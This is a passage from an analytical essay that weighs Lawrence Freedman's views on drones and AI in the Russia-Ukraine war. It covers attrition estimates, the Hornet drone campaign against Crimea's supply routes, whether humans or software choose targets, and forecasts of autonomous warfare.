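He is more positive about Ukraine's long-range drones because Ukraine aims them mainly at Russia's capacity to fight and pay for the war. By late August 2025 they had put up to 20% of Russia's oil refining capacity out of action, at least temporarily, and some areas had begun rationing petrol. But Russia repairs its refineries, so Ukraine has to keep hitting them. Hill (2026), in *Ukraine Update*, describes a pause in the attacks from 15 to 30 October, during which repairs raised Russian fuel production. Production fell sharply when the strikes resumed. Hill is a blogger who believes that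 destroying fuel production is Ukraine's fastest way to win, so this account needs some caution.

Even a successful campaign may not persuade Putin to stop. Freedman gives two main reasons in his May 2026 post on the "cliff-edge fallacy", the idea that the regime must reach a limit. Putin is personally committed to returning Ukraine to Russian control, and he relies on generals who keep telling him the war is going well. Freedman quotes a *Financial Times* report that they had convinced him they could take all of the Donbas, Ukraine's eastern industrial region, by autumn.

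Freedman thinks an army can reach a limit, and on the podcast he described the "culminating point", an idea from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. An attacking army eventually becomes exhausted, and if it hasn't won by then, fighting on can endanger its own lines. Russian lines were already so thin in places that a few hundred Ukrainian soldiers could suddenly retake a chunk of territory. Russia's army could therefore pass its limit while Putin still believed in victory.

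In RAND's July 2026 commentary *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia*, Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin make the bolder argument that Ukraine is winning by attrition, because it is killing more Russian soldiers, faster, while its drones damage the economy that pays for the war. Ukraine's targets included killing 200 Russians for each square kilometre taken and eliminating at least 50,000 soldiers each month. Gentile and Radin put Russian deaths at over 300 a day, or about 9,000 a month, so most of the 50,000 would have to be wounded rather than killed.

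Some evidence supports their case. The Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian losses had exceeded recruitment since December 2025. A Ukrainian government initiative estimated that Russia was recruiting 940 contract soldiers a day early in 2026, when it needed at least 1,100 to meet its annual target. Both sides have reasons to distort such numbers, but Western officials told Bloomberg that Russia lost about 9,000 more soldiers in January than it could replace.

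Gentile and Radin are less sure that any of this will make Putin accept defeat. They point out that losing over 300 soldiers a day has produced little effective opposition in Russia. Their hopeful example is Germany in 1918, whose army collapsed after four years of attrition, but that is close to the cliff edge Freedman warns people not to count on.

Freedman would probably also object to the word "winning". Discussing Russia's advances, he complained to Jacobsen that people confuse inflicting more damage with winning the war, and the same objection applies to counting Russian casualties. In September, Freedman's *Can Putin be persuaded he is not winning?* (2026) described Ukraine's aim more modestly as a "hurting stalemate", in which both sides suffer and neither can win, so both become ready to negotiate. For that to work, Putin would have to recognise the stalemate.

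## Does his account support forecasts that AI will transform war?

In 2026 Ukraine tried to make Putin recognise that stalemate partly by cutting off supplies to occupied Crimea. One of its main weapons was the Hornet drone. Freedman mentioned it in April because the Russians were worried that it appeared to use AI. His fuller description, in his June post on Crimea, is his most detailed example of growing autonomy.

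### The Hornet and the siege of Crimea

Freedman puts the Hornet's range at up to 150 kilometres, its warhead at up to 5 kilograms and its price at $5,000 to $10,000. Its camera navigation and Starlink connection make it hard to jam. Its manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, was founded by the former Google head Eric Schmidt.

Much of the Hornet drone's range comes from modifications by the soldiers who use it. A drone officer in Ukraine's Azov Corps told The War Zone (*Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*) that a standard Hornet reaches only 50 kilometres. Ukrainian units changed the engines and communications, tested the modified drones in early winter and were using them in combat by about February 2026. By June the drones could reach 250 kilometres.

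The officer explained why attacking so far back is worthwhile. Close to the front, a soldier carries supplies in a backpack. Further back, supplies travel by car, then by truck, then by train. Destroying a car near the front might deprive Russia of 40 litres of fuel, whereas a road tanker carries several tonnes. Russia also has far more road to protect at that distance.

At the end of May Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced a "logistics lockdown" of the Russian army. Each drone unit took a section of road and sent drones there to hunt for targets. According to Euromaidan Press, one of the main roads where they hunted was the R-280 highway, which runs from Rostov in Russia to Crimea through the occupied cities of Mariupol and Melitopol.

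The Hornet was only part of the campaign. Other strikes hit railways, ferries and power stations. Freedman (2026) reported in *How do you solve a problem like Crimea?* that by the end of June, Crimea had no spare fuel for civilians and was under a state of emergency. In Comment is Freed's *Putin's energy crisis*, he described how drones then attacked ships queuing to enter the Sea of Azov, hitting 35 tankers in four days in July.

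Russia still holds Crimea, and Freedman never expected supply problems alone to force a quick withdrawal. But the attacks have continued. In *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare*, Axe (2026) reports that drones hit Russian trucks 770 times in September, up from 630 in August, although the trucks now travelled in convoys with their own air defence. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Strikes Six Bridges Along Critical Russian Military Supply Route to Crimea* reports that Ukraine had also struck six bridges along the R-280 by mid-November.

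Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). That is about 3,300 a month, or five for every truck hit in August. Hornets attack other targets too, and the count of trucks may be incomplete, but a great many Hornets probably miss or never arrive. Although they have AI on board, Ukraine still needs them in the large numbers that Freedman considers the main contribution of drones.

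### Who chooses the target?

Freedman quotes a report that Ukrainian pilots find the Hornet "easy to fly". But in The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), Cory Alpert wrote that Hornets were cutting supply routes "without human intervention". Other accounts suggest that a typical attack goes like this:

1. The drone finds its own way to its stretch of road, as Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets* explains.
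2. Its software compares the vehicles it sees with a database and labels those it recognises. In one video the label changes from "Unknown" to "Veh Arm", for an armoured vehicle.
3. The operator sees the labels on a screen and decides which target to attack, according to Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*.
4. From 300 to 500 metres away, the drone locks on to the target and dives by itself. Most jammers on vehicles are useless against this, but some drones miss because the software fails to allow for a small obstacle.

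So a human normally makes the choice in step 3, and software can do the rest. The Azov officer said the software could make that choice too, but that the corps leaves it to the operator as a matter of policy. Alpert therefore described a capability that this corps says it does not use. Rozouvan's source said most Hornet strikes used AI "guidance and targeting", which fits either account, because "targeting" could just mean labelling vehicles for the operator.

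One officer cannot speak for every unit, and a commander could drop the policy without a new drone. The manufacturer's position is also a little unclear. In April a source close to the company told Janes (2026) that it did not support fully autonomous target selection, but the source was discussing another of its drones, the Bumblebee, which also leaves the choice to a person. Either the Hornet differs from the Bumblebee or the soldiers have modified it.

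The Hornet fits Freedman's rule that AI does best on narrow problems with good data, since targeting a military truck on a known supply road is a fairly narrow problem. It fits less well with his belief that defence would suit automation better than attack. In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, Noah Sylvia describes Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets, which can in theory shoot down drones by themselves, though crews rarely if ever let them. Russia keeps changing its drones, so there is too little good data to train the software, and remote control by a person works better.

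Russia could make the Hornet's problem harder in the same way. It has painted trucks with stripes and swirls to confuse the software. Freedman also reported in July that Russians were smuggling fuel into the occupied territory in any available vehicle, including passenger cars. Software that recognises tankers cannot identify from the air which cars are carrying fuel. If crews start attacking cars, the problem is no longer narrow, and a mistake could kill civilians.

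### What the forecasters expect

Schmidt, whose company makes the Hornet, is also a prominent forecaster of AI warfare. In *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (Schmidt, 2025), a *Foreign Affairs* article, he and a co-author argued that drones had largely replaced traditional weapons, including tanks, artillery and aircraft. The article includes a disclosure that he invests in companies supplying drones to Ukraine. The two writers judged a unit's strength partly by its number of skilled drone operators, so humans were still central to the war they described.

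Schmidt gives a clearer forecast about autonomy in a 2026 interview with Gardels, in *AI & Drones*. He called the changes in Ukraine "the largest revolution in military affairs in history". He expects armies to send robots in first and people last, with humans supervising weapons and intervening when something looks wrong, but not necessarily approving each shot. His main reason is jamming. A drone that loses its link must either give up or finish the attack alone, and he thinks every serious army will choose to let it finish. He also fears that an army that insists on human approval will lose to one that doesn't, and compares this to the spread of poison gas in the First World War.

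David Petraeus, the retired American general, and Isaac Flanagan make a similar argument in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), also for *Foreign Affairs*. They write that the side that "waits for human approval before acting will lose". They expect drones, ground robots and boats to fight in formations of up to battalion size, coordinating even when commanders cannot reach them. Commanders would set limits beforehand. They might, for example, allow attacks on armoured vehicles in a certain corridor but require a human to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital. Petraeus and Flanagan want people to keep making decisions about escalation and judging whether a strike serves its political purpose.

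They also say this is a long way off. In March 2026 they counted thousands of drones with AI-assisted targeting among millions that people flew remotely. The Hornet has since raised the number, but it is still a small share. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that around 200,000 remotely controlled drones are launched in Ukraine each month. At that rate, 10,000 Hornets in three months would be less than 2% of the total.

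Kasapoğlu (2026), in *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine’s Drone Campaign*, thinks much of the change has already happened, and describes a battle "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". But Kasapoğlu includes human command in the network that fights this battle, and argues that manoeuvre now depends on first wearing down the enemy's sensors, supplies and command posts. Freedman would find much of that familiar. Kasapoğlu also considers Ukraine's battlefield data a strategic asset. According to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), Fedorov offered to let partners train AI models on such data after he met the head of the American software company Palantir.

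### Soldiers, victory and speed

These forecasts can easily lead people to expect that machines will replace soldiers, that the side with more autonomy will win, and that faster decisions will make wars short. Not all the forecasters go that far.

The siege of Crimea shows that drones can do some jobs that once needed an army. In RUSI's *Ukraine's deep strike campaign and changing capabilities* (2026), an analyst points out that Ukraine need not send troops to cut the land route to Crimea if its drones can cover the roads. Petraeus and Flanagan also describe an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 in which uncrewed vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on Russian positions. No soldier was exposed in the initial attack, but people steered every machine, and infantry then had to go in to take and hold the ground.

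Drones have also moved soldiers to safer jobs. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*, met a crew member who had spent years flying small drones near the front. He now helps launch heavier drones from a catapult, and their pilots can be anywhere in Ukraine. Drones also create work for the enemy. The Azov officer said Russia was posting people with shotguns every 50 metres along critical roads. At that spacing, 100 kilometres of road would need 2,000 people on duty at once, plus others to relieve them.

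Freedman told the CSIS podcast that many of Ukraine's drones had simply made up for its shortages of soldiers and artillery. This describes their role better than saying they replaced soldiers and artillery. A country with enough of both might still want drones but would not use them in the same way.

The evidence that autonomy decides who wins is weaker still. The lead in drones has changed hands twice since the summer of 2025, while people still flew nearly all of them. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst attributes Ukraine's recovery partly to better use of drones, but "much more" to better integration of them with infantry, artillery and other tools. Ukrainian casualties fell as a result, and brigades began to recover their strength. Sylvia likewise thinks that AI and automation have mattered less than connecting Ukraine's many separate systems.

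This does not fully refute the forecasters. Schmidt says the whole system should be studied, not just the drone, and Petraeus and Flanagan think victory will go to whoever works out how to command autonomous weapons and has enough of them. Sylvia attributes AI's limited role to its need for reliable data from systems that armies have already connected. AI may well matter more as Ukraine connects more of these systems.

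The Azov officer gives a better reason to doubt that jamming will make full autonomy unavoidable. The officer estimated that electronic warfare accounts for only about 10% of the effort to stop drones. Much of the rest involves nets, shotguns and interceptor drones, which work whether or not a human is controlling the drone. The officer was attacking supply roads, and jamming probably matters more at the front. But the officer also thought the side that adapts faster would win, which is closer to Freedman's idea of war as a duel than to a race for autonomy.

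The war in Ukraine has not been short. Freedman pointed out to CSIS that it has already lasted longer than the Soviet Union's war against Germany. Ukraine's campaign against supply routes was part of a push to end the fighting quickly in 2026, but Farrell reports that Russia stepped up its war effort instead. Software can cut the time between seeing a truck and hitting it to seconds, but it does much less to shorten the months it takes to run an army out of fuel. It also cannot determine when Putin will consider Russia's losses too high. Freedman told the podcast that Ukraine can encourage Moscow to reconsider, but that the decision has to come from the Kremlin.

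Some forecasters agree with Freedman on this. Flanagan wrote in his newsletter that Ukraine's long-range strikes have changed the war's character, but he does not claim they will end it. He recalls that the Second World War went on for another year after the Allies destroyed Germany's fuel production in 1944. Ukraine is a poor test of what would happen if only one side had large autonomous formations, because neither side has them. Freedman's evidence therefore shows that fast decisions have not shortened this war, but leaves open whether they could shorten another.

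### Freedman's concession

Freedman told CSIS that he tends to play down technology as a driver of strategy, but that "in this case, it's been very important." He credited drones with creating the kill zone, making it hard for Russian units even to approach it, and attacking Russian refineries.

This is a real concession, but it concerns drones much more than AI. A few months earlier, he had told Jacobsen that Ukraine keeps its drone designs simple, concentrates on software and uses AI "quite effectively", but he did not suggest that AI was deciding the war. He also did not accept that technology dictates strategy. Both sides have long-range drones, yet he told CSIS that he could see the strategy behind Ukraine's strikes, while Russia kept attacking cities and infrastructure much as it had since October 2022. He also wondered why Russia had not made more of its advantages in manpower and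 manufacturing, and blamed its leaders' lack of imagination.

Freedman's view of AI itself comes through in *AI, Automation, and War* (Freedman, 2026), his March review of the sociologist Anthony King's book of that title. King argues that AI helps people make decisions and does not replace them, and that politics and society shape how armies use it. He also worries about armed forces' growing reliance on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir. Freedman called much writing about AI and war "hyperbolic and speculative" and found it refreshing that King stuck to current military practice, in a passage quoted on The Portobello Bookshop's page for the book. This praise doesn't mean that Freedman agrees with all of King's argument, but the argument is close to what he told the Lords in 2023.

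A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo raises a serious problem with King's argument, which is that in the Israeli targeting King describes, a person still makes the decision but does little more than approve the software's choice. King reports that one Israeli AI system in Gaza increased the number of targets from at most 100 a year to 100 a day. Another produced 428 a day, and officers had 20 seconds to confirm that a target was male. At that speed, one officer could approve a day's list in under two and a half hours.

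The same could happen to a Hornet operator who chooses between labels on a screen. Whether it does depends on how long the operator has to decide and how often operators reject the software's suggestions, and the Azov officer gave neither figure. Freedman is right to insist on a human in the loop for attacks, but he needs to say what that human must have time to do.

His layered view of war can also be criticized as impossible to disprove, since it fits either outcome: drones are an important new layer if they dominate, and the old layers have survived if infantry still matters. But Freedman made a more specific claim in his Lords evidence, that what is already there normally takes up "the bulk of activity". That can be tested, though the result depends on the measure used. Small drones now cause most casualties near the front, so the claim no longer holds there by that measure, but it still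 holds for the number of soldiers needed to take and hold ground.

Freedman's own account of the front also counts somewhat against the layered view. If large mechanised assaults are over, an old layer can largely disappear, at least for a time. The view would be clearly wrong if an army could give up its infantry and artillery and still hold territory, but Ukraine has come nowhere near doing that.

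### Is Ukraine a guide to other wars?

When the CSIS hosts asked Freedman for historical parallels, he said he saw none, because there had never been a front line like this one. He called it "quite unique" and thought it would be hard to reproduce even in a future war. The two armies have faced each other for so long that they know each other well and struggle to achieve surprise. He had already told the Lords that the Americans would have fought the war very differently.

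These remarks weaken the case for treating Ukraine as a preview of the next war, but they also weaken Freedman's own argument. If the front is unique, its long stalemate cannot show that AI would fail to produce a quick result elsewhere. An air force that could fly freely over the enemy's rear might destroy many drone crews and workshops before a kill zone formed. Russia has air superiority by Freedman's account, but it has not done this.

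Ukraine's way of fighting also depends on things that another country might not have. Kasapoğlu warns that its drones rely heavily on Chinese parts and materials, which NATO could hardly count on in a war with China. Freedman wrote in June that Starlink made the Hornet impervious to Russian electronic warfare. But Starlink does not protect Ukraine from decisions by SpaceX, which runs it. In November, Kryzhanivska (2026) wrote in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that new speed limits on Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, had reportedly caused every mission using it to fail. The affected crews included those hunting Russian drones, though the brief does not mention Hornets. The reported failures still illustrate the dependence on Musk that Freedman had described to the Lords.

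Ukraine's speed in adapting may be the hardest thing to copy. Petraeus and Flanagan say Ukraine updates drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. The Azov officer complained that the United States mostly hands drones to its units without thinking about how the units might rebuild them, and recommended that every unit have its own drone laboratory.

The value of cheap drones in large numbers does seem to carry over to other wars. Schmidt notes that Iran fired waves of cheap, accurate drones during its war with the United States and Israel, forcing the defenders to use expensive missiles. He adds that even if the defenders stopped 97% of the drones, the rest could sink a tanker or hit an oil terminal. Freedman had made the same calculation about Ukraine's cities. The Gulf has no trenches or four-year-old front line, so this is decent evidence that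 Freedman's point about mass holds beyond Ukraine, though that point does not depend on drones choosing their own targets.
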